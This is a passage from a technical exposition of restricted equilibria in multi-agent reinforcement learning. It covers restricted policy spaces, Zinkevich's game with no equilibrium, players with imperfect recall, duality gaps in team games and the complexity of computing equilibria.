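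$$\hat T(s,\hat a,s') = \sum_{a} \left(\prod_{i} \tau_i(s,\hat a_i,a_i)\right) T(s,a,s').$$

For an agent that explores 10% of the time, choosing an action in the implicit game means taking it with probability 0.9 and otherwise taking a random one.

The implicit game models a broken actuator by giving the broken action the transitions and rewards of whatever the agent does instead. Suppose a robot plays rock-paper-scissors with a hand that can no longer form scissors and makes a rock when it tries, so it can play only rock or paper. In equilibrium, the robot plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3, and its opponent plays paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3. The robot loses 1/3 of a point per round on average.

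Reward shaping changes the rewards but not the actions or transitions. A designer might reward a soccer robot for moving the ball up the field because goals are too rare to learn from. The robot then learns to play well in the game with the extra reward, even where passing backwards would be the best way to score.

In both cases the implicit game is itself a stochastic game, so under discounting Fink's theorem guarantees that it has an equilibrium. With the broken hand, neither player can improve on its equilibrium play using the moves it has, but with shaped rewards an agent may be able to do better by the original score. Suppose a designer gives one rock-paper-scissors player an extra point whenever it plays rock. The implicit game then has an equilibrium in which this player plays each move a third of the time, while its opponent plays paper with probability 2/3 and rock with probability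 1/3. By the original score the shaped player earns 0, but it could earn 1/3 a round by never playing rock.

In implicit games, each agent can choose its action probabilities separately in every state. An agent cannot do this if it cannot tell two states apart or if its network uses the same weights in all states.

### Restricted policy spaces

The more general model simply lists what the agent can play. A restricted policy space $\overline\Pi_i$ is a non-empty, compact subset of agent $i$'s stationary stochastic policies $\Pi_i$. It covers every limitation mentioned so far except reward shaping, which changes what the agent wants and leaves its policies alone. A restricted best response is a policy that does best among the playable ones:

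$$\overline{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \underset{\pi_i \in \overline\Pi_i}{\arg\max}\; V_i^{\langle \pi_i,\pi_{-i}\rangle}.$$

A restricted equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a restricted best response to the others.

Compact means closed and bounded. Probabilities are always bounded, so compactness only requires that the limit of a sequence of playable policies also be playable. Without this, an agent may have no best response. Neural networks usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides by the total. Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022) point out in *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* that finite outputs never give an action probability zero. If one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, the agent can choose the better action with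 probability 0.99 or 0.999 but never 1, so for every policy it can play there is a better one.

Bounding the network's outputs or weights solves the problem. If the two outputs must lie between −5 and 5, the agent's best response is to choose the better action with the highest probability it can, about 0.99995. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove a similar result for whole networks. For common activation functions, the functions that networks of a fixed size can compute do not form a closed set under standard measures of average distance, but they do once the weights are bounded. Clipping weights to a fixed range is common in practice, so compactness is a mild assumption.

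Restricted agents also need Bowling and Veloso's weaker goal of maximizing value from one given start state, rather than from every state. Suppose a robot cannot tell two corridors apart, and the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Always turning left is best from the first corridor and worst from the second, so no playable policy is best from both. With a fixed start state, each policy has a single value, which varies continuously with the policy. The set of playable policies is compact, so one of them attains the maximum value, and a restricted best response always exists. Under average reward, the two goals are equivalent in ergodic games because a policy's value is the same from every state.

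Standard methods for finding the best policy can also fail here. DeWeese and Qu (2026) note in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* that picking the highest-valued action in each state may produce a policy outside the restricted set.

### Restricted equilibria and Nash equilibria

If the limited agents can still play a Nash equilibrium, it is also a restricted equilibrium. No agent can gain by switching to any other policy, so none can gain by switching to one it can still play. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who must give every move a probability of at least 0.05 can still play the Nash equilibrium, which gives each move a probability of one third.

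The converse fails. If every agent has only one playable policy, those policies form a restricted equilibrium however badly they do. Bowling and Veloso give a less trivial example, in which one rock-paper-scissors player must play paper exactly half the time but may divide the other half between rock and scissors as it likes. That rules out the game's only Nash equilibrium. In effect the limited player chooses between two mixed moves, half rock and half paper, or half paper and half scissors. The unrestricted player's expected payoffs are:

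| Unrestricted player's move | Against half rock, half paper | Against half paper, half scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1/2 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1/2 |

Scissors does better than rock in both columns, so the unrestricted player never plays rock. The limited player chooses the rock-and-paper mix with probability 2/3, which makes paper and scissors equally good for the unrestricted player. Overall, the limited player plays rock with probability 1/3, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/6. The unrestricted player plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, which makes the limited player's two mixes equally good. The unrestricted player earns 1/6 a round, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium of the game without the restriction.

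Limiting the policies an agent can play never helps that agent in a zero-sum game, or in a team game, where all agents receive the same reward, but it can help in other games. If the Bach-lover in Bach or Stravinsky can only go to the Bach concert, the other player's best response is to go there too. The Bach-lover gets 2, and the two equilibria that were worse for it disappear.

### Restricted, approximate and "restricted game" equilibria

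In a restricted equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to another policy it can play, but there is no limit on what it could gain from policies it cannot play. In an approximate equilibrium, an agent could gain at most a small amount by switching to any policy, playable or not. If the limited player above could play freely, it would switch to rock and earn 1/3 instead of losing 1/6, so the exploitability is 1/2. Zhang and colleagues and *KrwEmd* (2025) average the gains over the players instead of adding them, which gives 1/4. Conversely, two unrestricted players who both throw rock slightly more than a third of the time are at an approximate equilibrium but not a restricted one, because each can gain a little by playing paper.

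Pattathil and colleagues call this idea an in-class Nash equilibrium. Economists have a related notion, the restricted perceptions equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the example of agents whose policies may depend on prices but not on the full distribution behind them.

PSRO uses confusingly similar terms. Its restricted game contains only the policies found so far, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* calls these populations restricted policy sets. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) even uses "restricted equilibrium" for an equilibrium of that game. But PSRO extends its population by searching outside it, while a restricted policy space contains everything the agent can ever play. When the population holds only rock and paper, always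 playing paper is an equilibrium of the restricted game, but it is not a restricted equilibrium for players who can also play scissors. PSRO's restricted game always has an equilibrium because agents can mix over the population, but a restricted policy space need not allow mixing.

### The limits of present-day agents

Kakutani's theorem requires a convex set, so when an agent cannot play some policies, it matters whether the ones it can play form a convex set. They do if, for any two playable policies, the agent can also play every policy obtained by averaging their action probabilities with the same weights in every state. Convexity alone does not guarantee an equilibrium in games with several states.

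**Network weights.** The policies a fixed-size network can represent generally do not form a convex set, because averaging two networks' weights is not the same as averaging their outputs. Suppose a policy has a single weight $\theta$ and gives three actions probabilities in proportion to $1$, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$. At $\theta = 3$ it nearly always picks the third action, and at $\theta = -3$ it nearly always picks the first. The average of these two policies picks the first and third actions about 48% of the time each, but the only playable policy that gives those two actions equal probability picks all three actions a third of the time each.

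Petersen and colleagues prove that the set of functions that networks of a fixed size can compute is not convex for any common type of neuron. For many types, including the widely used ReLU, the set remains non-convex even after adding every function within any fixed distance of it. Their theorem concerns functions on a continuous range of inputs. When the set of states is finite, a network big enough to represent every policy on it does not restrict the agent's choice of policy. Pattathil and colleagues get a convex set by assuming a special structure for the inputs to a softmax policy, which in effect forces some of the actions to have equal probability. They warn that without convexity an equilibrium may not exist.

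**State abstraction.** An agent that treats several states as one must use the same action probabilities in all of them. If the agent can randomise, the set of such policies is convex, because the average of any two also uses the same probabilities in all of those states. The same holds when each agent observes only part of the state, which DeWeese and Qu note is common in traffic control, power systems and robotics.

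Policy gradient can still get stuck at a policy that is not a restricted best response, even with a single agent and a convex set of policies. In an example that DeWeese and Qu use, an agent moves between a left and a right state and must go right with the same probability in both. Changing state costs 2, staying left costs 1 and staying right costs nothing. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left, always going right costs 1.2 in total and always going left costs 5.4. An agent that always goes left does worse if it goes right slightly more often, because it usually incurs a cost of 2 to leave and another 2 to come back. The total cost starts to fall only once the probability of going right exceeds about 0.32, so policy gradient can get stuck at always going left.

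**Short memory.** Letting agents forget information can simplify a large game. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, let each player choose its action probabilities independently in every situation it can distinguish. The set of these strategies is convex, but expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities, so an equilibrium may not exist.

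*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of a taxi driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed a junction, which it calls absentmindedness. If he turns left with probability $x$ each time, his expected payoff is $x^2 + 4x(1-x)$. Always turning left gives 1 and always turning right gives 0, but turning left with probability 2/3 gives 4/3. Choosing randomly between the two fixed plans before setting off gives at most 1, so for a forgetful agent, randomising at every step is not equivalent to randomising once at the start.

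**Gaussian policies.** Robots and simulated bodies often choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much torque to apply to a joint. According to *Beyond Distributions* (2025), widely used algorithms such as PPO and SAC have the network output the mean and variance of a Gaussian, or bell curve, from which the agent draws its action. The set of these policies is not convex. Suppose one policy steers a driver to the left of an obstacle and another steers to the right, each with a narrow bell curve. An equal mixture of the two has two peaks, which no single bell curve can reproduce, and averaging their means would steer the driver into the obstacle.

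Tessler, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019), in *Distributional Policy Optimization*, prove that even a single agent can end up far from optimal when it is limited to Gaussian policies. For any initial Gaussian policy, there are problems in which policy gradient with limited step sizes falls short of the optimal value by nearly half or more.

**One network for several agents.** Several agents often share one network so that every agent's experience helps train it. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a common technique and notes that too much sharing can stop agents from behaving differently. If the agents cannot tell themselves apart, the only possible joint policies are those in which everyone plays the same policy. The set of these joint policies is convex if the set of individual policies is. However, it does not fit the model of restricted policy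 spaces, in which each agent has its own set of policies and can switch policies alone.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which sharing a policy greatly reduces the agents' payoff. An even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1. All of them receive 1 if the first half choose one number and the second half choose the other, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can always get 1. Agents with a shared policy do best by each tossing a coin, which succeeds with probability $2/2^n$, or about 0.2% for ten agents. No agent could do better by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even if agents are allowed separate policies. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove that the best shared policy is always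 such an equilibrium in symmetric games where all agents have the same payoff. They also find that these equilibria are often unstable if several agents change together.

A shared network can behave differently for each agent if its input identifies the agent, as *MD-BED* (2026) explains for teams that design experiments. For language-model agents, the prompt can identify the agent. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one network rewrites queries, selects documents and writes answers, and only the prompt distinguishes the three agents. Sharing the network did not impair any of the three roles, although the paper warns that it can make training unstable as the number of agents grows. Because the agents share weights, an update that improves one agent's policy can also change the others' policies.

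## Games with no restricted equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors has no restricted equilibrium if both players can play only deterministic policies, because in each of the nine joint policies at least one player can gain by switching. In the three ties, either player could gain 1 by switching to the move that beats the other's. In the other six, the loser could gain 2 by switching to the move that beats the winner's. If the players start from rock against paper and take turns switching to a best response, they pass through all six joint policies that have a winner and return to rock against paper after six switches.

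A game can lack a restricted equilibrium even when only one player is restricted. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the row player can use any probabilities but the column player must be deterministic. If the column player settles on rock, the row player's only best response is to always throw paper, and then the column player would rather throw scissors. The same happens if the column player settles on paper or scissors, so no equilibrium exists.

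Because Q-learners end up with deterministic policies, Bowling and Veloso conclude that in many games a Q-learner and another best-response learner cannot both converge. This holds in rock-paper-scissors even if the other learner can randomise, as WoLF-PHC can. Exploration does not help, because a Q-learner that throws at random 10% of the time plays its highest-valued move with probability 0.93, and the best response is still the move that beats it. Q-learners can converge in games with a deterministic equilibrium, such as Bach or Stravinsky.

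Bowling and Veloso prove that a matrix game always has a restricted equilibrium if every agent's restricted policy space is convex. Their result does not cover a space of three isolated policies, which is not convex. Martin Zinkevich found a counterexample showing that the result does not extend to games with several states.

### A convex restriction with no equilibrium

Zinkevich's game is zero-sum and has three states. In the start state, the column player chooses L or R, the row player's choice of U or D has no effect, and nobody earns anything. L leads to the left state and R to the right state. In either state, both players act again, the row player wins the amount below from the column player, and the game returns to the start. These payoffs reproduce the best responses that Bowling and Veloso describe.

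| Row player's action | Left state, column plays L | Left state, column plays R | Right state, column plays L | Right state, column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row player earns 1 in all but two cases. The column player wins a round only if it plays L twice and the row player plays D, or if it plays R twice and the row player plays U.

Without restrictions, the row player chooses U in the left state and D in the right state and always earns 1. Now suppose each player must use the same action probabilities in all three states, as if it could not tell them apart. This restriction is a state abstraction, so it is convex.

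Let $p$ be the probability of U and $q$ the probability of L. The column player draws two Ls with probability $q^2$ and two Rs with probability $(1-q)^2$, so the row player's expected payoff per round is

$$u(p,q) = 1 - q^2(1-p) - (1-q)^2 p = 1 - p + 2pq - q^2.$$

A round takes two steps and every round is alike, so the discounted total from the start state is $u$ times $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, and the average reward per step is $u/2$. Both are proportional to $u$, so the players have the same best responses whether reward is discounted or averaged.

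**The column player's best responses.** The column player wants to minimize $u$. For a fixed $p$, the term $-q^2$ makes the graph of $u$ against $q$ an arch, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. Always playing L ($q=1$) gives the row player $p$, and always playing R ($q=0$) gives it $1-p$. The column player should therefore always play L if $p$ is below 1/2 and always play R if $p$ is above 1/2. If $p$ is exactly 1/2, L and R each give the row player 1/2, and every mixture gives it more. For example, tossing a coin each time gives it 3/4, because the two tosses disagree half the time.

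Raising $p$ changes $u$ at the rate $2q-1$, so the row player's best response is to always play U if $q$ is above one half and always play D if it is below. At one half, every $p$ gives the same payoff.

In an equilibrium, the column player would have to always play L or always play R, since nothing else is ever a best response. If it always plays L, the row player's only best response is to always play U. The column player's only best response to that is to always play R. The row player's only best response is then to always play D, which leads the column player back to L. These best responses form a cycle, so the game has no restricted equilibrium, deterministic or otherwise.

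The restricted policy space is convex, but the column player's best responses to $p = 1/2$ are two isolated policies. Kakutani's theorem requires the set of best responses to be convex, so it does not apply. The set is not convex because the column player uses $q$ twice in a round, which makes its payoff nonlinear in $q$.

Each player still has a policy with the best worst case:

- The row player's worst case is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. It is highest at $p=1/2$, so the row player can guarantee itself 1/2. This is the max-min value.
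- Against a known $q$, the row player's best response earns it $2q-q^2$ if $q$ is at least one half and $1-q^2$ otherwise. Both expressions are lowest at $q=1/2$, so the column player can hold the row player to 3/4 but no lower. This is the min-max value.

The duality gap is 1/4, and the player who commits last gains that amount. If both play their worst-case policies, the row player earns 3/4, but the column player can reduce this to 1/2 by always playing L.

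A gap between the max-min and min-max values rules out an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, whatever policies the players have. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) proves that an equilibrium exists exactly when the two values are equal and some policy attains each of them. Suppose both equal $V$. The row player then has a policy that earns at least $V$ against every opposing policy, and the column player has one that concedes at most $V$. When these two policies meet, the payoff is exactly $V$ and neither player can improve on it. Conversely, suppose an equilibrium has payoff $V$. The column player has no better reply, so the row player's policy earns at least $V$ against every opposing policy, and the max-min value is at least $V$. Likewise, the min-max value is at most $V$. Since max-min can never exceed min-max, both equal $V$.

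The gap also limits how close the players can get to an equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that a zero-sum game with an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium has a duality gap of at most $2\varepsilon$, so Zinkevich's game has no $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with $\varepsilon$ below 1/8. The true limit is about 0.21, the amount each player could still gain per round by switching from the closest joint policy, $p=1/2$ and $q=1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71). Both limits are large for a game where a round is worth at most 1.

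In Bowling and Veloso's version, the column player's choice leads to the opposite state with a small probability $\delta$. This noise makes every state reachable whatever the players do, as the theory of average reward requires. The best responses and the min-max value of 3/4 stay the same, but the max-min value rises to $(1+\delta)/2$, so the gap narrows slightly, to 0.2 when $\delta$ is 0.1.

Both players must also be restricted for the game to have no equilibrium. If only the column player is restricted, the row player again plays U on the left and D on the right and earns 1. If only the row player is restricted, the column player can toss a coin in the start state and then repeat the same letter, because it can see which state it has reached. With $p=1/2$ this is an equilibrium, and the row player's value is 1/2. One therefore cannot tell whether a restriction is harmless by looking at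 a single agent.

### Players that forget

The column player has to be unpredictable, but its two draws also have to agree. An agent that forgets its own earlier decisions has the same difficulty, and game theorists had been studying such agents for decades. They usually describe a game as a tree of moves in which a player may be unable to tell some positions apart. They call a stochastic policy in such a game a behavioural strategy and a mixture of policies a mixed strategy. The two are not equivalent without perfect recall, as in the case of the forgetful taxi driver.

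Designers sometimes make agents forget on purpose. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker discarded unimportant details of the past so that they could model the present more finely. Privacy is another reason, since a driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to store information about that person.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott et al., 2023) gives a small example based on matching pennies. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Suppose that Bob wins 1 from Alice if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two choices differ, he loses by forfeit.

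Let $x$ be the probability that Bob submits heads, $y$ the probability that he confirms heads, and $a$ the probability that Alice chooses heads. Bob wins with probability

$$a\,xy + (1-a)(1-x)(1-y).$$

If Alice favours heads, Bob's only best response is to submit and confirm heads. If she favours tails, his only best response is to submit and confirm tails. If she tosses a fair coin, Bob wins half of the games in which his two choices agree, so he does best by ensuring that they always agree. He can do this only by always choosing heads or always choosing tails, so all his best responses are deterministic. But if Bob always chooses one side, Alice's best response is to always choose the other, and Bob then does better by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

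If Bob commits first, Alice picks whichever side suits her, and he wins with a probability equal to the smaller of $xy$ and $(1-x)(1-y)$. That is at most 1/4, which he gets by tossing a fair coin both times. If Alice commits first, he can win at least half the time. The column player in Zinkevich's game also wins a quarter of the rounds if it commits first and half if it commits second, because it is in effect in Bob's position with the added constraint $x = y$. Choosing the two probabilities separately doesn't help Bob, since the two draws are still independent. To remove the gap between committing first and committing second, he would need to mix policies by tossing one coin and remembering the result.

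Fox and colleagues also consider an absent-minded Bob, who forgets whether he has already decided. The coin starts heads up, and Bob may turn it over. If he leaves it alone, he later sees heads and decides again, and he loses 2 if he turns it then. If he turns the coin with probability $t$ each time he decides and Alice tosses a fair coin, the ordinary payoffs cancel out and his expected payoff is $-2t(1-t)$, which is negative unless $t$ is 0 or 1. Whatever Alice does, his best response is again deterministic, and there is again no equilibrium.

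Wichardt published the standard counterexample for forgetful players in 2008. *Imperfect-Recall Games* presents a variant of it as a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter chooses a side before the whistle, forgets the choice, and must choose again before kicking. With that paper's payoffs, the duality gap is 1.

Games in which players forget can still have an equilibrium. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) shows that a two-player game in which players forget only their own past actions has an equilibrium exactly when the same game with perfect memory has one in which each player behaves identically in all the positions that player would confuse in the original game.

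Bob's game fails the test because, if he could remember his submission, he would submit heads or tails with equal probability and then always confirm what he had submitted. He would confirm heads in one position and tails in the other, but forgetful Bob cannot tell those positions apart. In more general games, where players may forget other things too, such an equilibrium with restored memory is still sufficient for the forgetful game to have one, but not necessary. Čermák and colleagues give an example in which an equilibrium of the forgetful game stops being one once the player can remember.

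### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

That test is hard to apply in practice. Čermák and colleagues prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard even in zero-sum games with two players who forget only their own actions. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them. Finding a best response is easy in these games, so the difficulty is in finding two policies that are best responses to each other.

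If players may forget other things as well, the problem gets harder. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that deciding whether an exact equilibrium exists is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The approximate version is to distinguish games that have an exact equilibrium from games that do not even have an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. It is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that most theorists believe to be strictly harder than NP. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply, much as an equilibrium is a joint policy that withstands every deviation. This completeness result holds even for two-player zero-sum games in which the players always know whether they have moved before, and even if $\varepsilon$ is not especially small.

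The proof combines a game that has no equilibrium with another game in which it is hard to work out how much player 1 can guarantee itself. Player 2 moves first and can either stop, for a payoff of 0, or continue, in which case chance picks one of the two games. If player 2 ever continues, the players sometimes reach the game with no equilibrium, where at least one of them will want to change strategy. So the combined game has an equilibrium only if player 2 is willing to always stop. That depends on what player 1 can guarantee in the hard game, so a fast way to decide whether an equilibrium exists would also solve the hard game quickly.

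These results concern the worst case, and there are algorithms for particular games. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives one that divides the space of joint policies into smaller and smaller regions and tests each of them. Its running time grows exponentially with the total number of actions in the players' decisions, but is manageable if that number is small. Zheng and colleagues write down polynomial conditions that every equilibrium must satisfy and search the solutions with a series of increasingly large convex optimisation problems. The method approaches an equilibrium if there is one and otherwise certifies that there is none, and for almost all games it finishes after finitely many steps. The hardness results still apply, since the number of steps and the size of the problems can be very large.

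### Teams whose members randomise separately

If two people who cannot talk to each other took over Bob's two decisions, one submitting the coin and the other confirming it, they would face the same problem as Bob, with the same chances of winning. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this correspondence precise in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*. A team whose members see different things is like a single player who keeps forgetting what the other members know, and when the members randomise independently, it is like that player using a behavioural strategy. Bridge partners are such a team, since they cannot see each other's cards.

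The one difference when two teammates replace one forgetful player is that the game has three players. Nash's theorem applies to them as individuals, because each sets only its own probabilities and its payoff is linear in them. Bob's game has a Nash equilibrium in which everyone tosses a fair coin and the team wins a quarter of the time. If one teammate changes its probabilities alone, the team still wins a quarter of the time, because the other's coin matches its choice only half the time. The teammates could win half the time if they both switched to heads, but a Nash equilibrium considers only deviations by one player.

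Whether a restricted equilibrium exists depends on who counts as a player. If the team is one agent whose restricted policy space contains only independent randomising, the game has no restricted equilibrium, but if each member is a separate agent, it has one that is bad for the team. A training method that updates the whole team at once can change all the members' policies together, so it can move away from an equilibrium among the individuals.

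Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller proved in 1997 that when a team plays against a single opponent, the team's best worst-case policy is always part of an equilibrium among the individual players, and no such equilibrium is better for the team. In Bob's game, that policy is to flip two fair coins.

With teams on both sides, the duality gap can be almost as large as the payoffs allow. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, consider a game between two teams of $k$ players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. If only one team is unanimous, it wins 1 from the other. If neither is, they tie. If both are unanimous, they play matching pennies, where team A wins if the teams chose the same number and team B wins if they chose different ones.

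Suppose that team A has to commit first. If its members all toss fair coins, they are unanimous for 0 with probability $1/2^k$. Team B can reply by all choosing 0, which wins unless team A is unanimous for 0, and so earns an average of $1 - 2/2^k$. Schulman and Vazirani show that no other choice of probabilities does better for team A. By symmetry, team B loses the same amount if it has to commit first. The duality gap is therefore

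$$2\left(1 - 2^{1-k}\right).$$

The gap is 0 for teams of one, as von Neumann's theorem implies. It is 1 for teams of two, 1.5 for teams of three, and about 1.996 for teams of ten. It cannot exceed 2, because the payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If each team could toss one shared coin that the other team couldn't see, the gap would be 0 and the game would be worth 0 to both teams.

This game has the largest possible gap among games in which every player has two actions. To prove it, Schulman and Vazirani show that for any coordinated plan of a team of $k$ players, the players can choose their actions independently so that every joint action keeps at least $1/2^{k-1}$ of its probability in the plan. For example, if a team of two plans to play two 0s half the time and two 1s half the time, the players can toss separate coins and produce each pair a quarter of the time, half as often as planned.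 Matching each player's action frequencies in the plan does not give a useful bound in general. If players have more than two actions each, the largest possible gap approaches 2 even faster as the teams grow.

A team can be at a disadvantage even if only some of its members commit first. In the same game, if two members of team A choose their probabilities before anyone on team B does, team B can earn at least 1/2, however large the teams are. Either "both choose 0" or "both choose 1" has a probability of at most 1/4, and team B bets against that event by unanimously choosing its number. Swapping two players in the order of commitment can therefore change the value of the game by 1/4 or more. Schulman and Vazirani also construct games in which the gap stays above a fixed amount as the teams grow, but the effect of any single swap shrinks towards zero. A small effect from swapping two players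 therefore does not show that the teams are near an equilibrium.

### How hard team equilibria are to find

An equilibrium among the individual members always exists, but the difficulty of finding one depends on the game. With one player on each side, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly. For a team against one opponent, Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) prove in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* that finding an approximate equilibrium is complete for CLS, a class of problems that can be solved by repeated small improvements, though perhaps very slowly. Gradient steps on the team's worst-case payoff, followed by a linear program for the opponent's policy, find an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. The method is therefore practical at moderate precision but may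 be slow if $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

That proof of hardness needed a large team, but *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a team of two. In its construction, the opponent punishes the two teammates for behaving differently, which turns an ordinary team game into the harder problem of finding an equilibrium in which both behave the same way. The paper also gives a three-player game of this kind whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, so it can't be written exactly in fractions.

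Adding a second opponent makes the problem harder again. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium with two players on each side is PPAD-complete. This is as hard as finding one in a general-sum game, even though there are only two opposed interests. The result holds even if $\varepsilon$ shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game, so the kind of method that works against a single opponent cannot work here unless every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm. It is not known how hard the problem is when $\varepsilon$ is a fixed constant.

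The 2025 theorem applies more directly to self-play. It covers zero-sum problems that look the same from both sides, and training methods in which both sides follow the same learning rule. Unless every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm, no such method is guaranteed to quickly reach even a point where neither side can gain by making a small change. Earlier work had shown case by case that several popular learning rules fail to converge in games between teams of two, and the hardness results help to explain why.

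Finding a team's best worst-case policy is even harder than finding an equilibrium among its members. It is NP-hard even against a single opponent. For games with many moves and private information on both sides, Carminati and colleagues prove that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if teammates randomise independently. If teammates can agree on a randomly chosen joint plan before play, which guarantees that the teams have an equilibrium, the problem drops to the class $\Delta_2^P$. A computer could solve problems in this class quickly if it could get instant answers to NP problems.

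Carminati and colleagues also give a way to solve such games when teammates know nearly the same things. They replace each team with one imaginary player who knows only what every member knows, and who tells each member what to do for every piece of private information that member might hold. This player never forgets anything, so standard methods apply. The new game is larger, and its size grows exponentially with a measure of how much the teammates' information differs. On standard test games, their method was much faster than earlier ones when that measure was low.

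## When a restricted equilibrium is guaranteed

Bowling and Veloso prove (Lemma 1) that a stochastic game has a restricted equilibrium if every agent's restricted policy space is convex and its set of restricted best responses is also convex, whatever the others play. Zinkevich's game violates the second condition. It has no restricted equilibrium because the column player has two isolated best responses to a row player who mixes evenly, and every mixture of the two does worse.

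The proof applies Kakutani's theorem much as Nash did, but over only the joint policies that the agents can play. This set is closed, bounded and convex because each agent's own policy space is. A best response always exists because values vary continuously with the policy, and the lemma assumes that the sets of best responses are convex. The theorem also requires that if a sequence of the other agents' policies converges, and a sequence of best responses to them converges too, the limiting response is a best response to the limiting policies. If it were not, it might earn 5 against them while another playable policy earned 5.4. Because values change continuously, far enough along the sequence the other policy would earn more than 5.3 and the best response less than 5.1, which is a contradiction.

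The best-response sets can all be convex only if the restricted policy spaces are convex. If an agent's reward is constant, every policy in its restricted space is a best response, so its best-response set is that whole space.

Bowling and Veloso then prove that restricted equilibria exist in five classes of games and limitations. Most of the proofs work by showing that the best-response sets are convex.

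### Games with one state

In a matrix game, convex restrictions guarantee that a restricted equilibrium exists. As in Nash's proof, any mixture of two best responses is as good as either, and convexity makes the mixture playable. If the set of playable policies has finitely many corners, we can also treat each corner as an action and apply Nash's theorem directly. A set with a curved boundary has infinitely many corners, so Bowling and Veloso cover the general case with J. B. Rosen's 1965 theorem on games in which each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy.

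One of Bowling and Veloso's examples is a version of Colonel Blotto in which two players divide regiments between two battlefields. The player with more regiments on a battlefield wins one point plus one for each regiment defeated there. One player has four regiments and the other has three, and with unrestricted play the stronger player wins 14/9 points on average. If the stronger player can place only two of its regiments and chance places the other two, there is a restricted equilibrium in which it sends its two together to a battlefield chosen at random. The opponent does the same with its three, and neither player wins anything on average. Bowling and Veloso ran WoLF-PHC for both players, without telling the opponent about the limitation, and the policies converged to the restricted equilibrium.

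Some neural network policies satisfy the condition. Suppose a softmax policy has a separate output for each action, and each output can take any value between −5 and 5. Then the only restriction on the probabilities is that none can be more than $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times another. Each such limit is a linear inequality, so the playable policies form a convex set. If a policy instead computes all its outputs from fewer weights, the playable policies can form a curve, as with the one-weight policy described earlier, and the theorem then does not apply.

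### Restrictions that treat each state separately

In games with several states, Bowling and Veloso use a stronger property, which they call statewise convexity. A restricted policy space is statewise convex if it consists of a convex set of action probabilities for each state, and the agent can combine its choices in different states freely. Equivalently, an agent that can play $\pi_i$ and $\pi_i'$ can also play every policy with action probabilities

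$$w(s)\,\pi_i(s,a) + (1-w(s))\,\pi_i'(s,a),$$

where each state has its own weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 1. Ordinary convexity requires this only when the weight is the same in every state. If an agent must act identically in two states, it can play "always left" and "always right", but it cannot go left in one state and right in the other. Its policy space is therefore convex but not statewise convex.

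Under discounted reward, statewise convex restrictions guarantee a restricted equilibrium in every stochastic game. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, the argument has two parts:

1. Some playable policy is best from every state at once. If one policy does better from some states and another does better from the rest, the agent can copy whichever does better in each state, and the combined policy is at least as good as both from everywhere.
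2. If two policies are both best from every state, they have the same value $V(s)$ in each one. Each policy $\pi_i$ satisfies
$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi_i(s,a)\,Q(s,a),$$
where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, given the others' fixed policies. The two policies have the same $V$ and therefore the same $Q$, so any average of them satisfies the same equations. Under discounting these equations have only one solution, so the average also has value $V(s)$ in every state.

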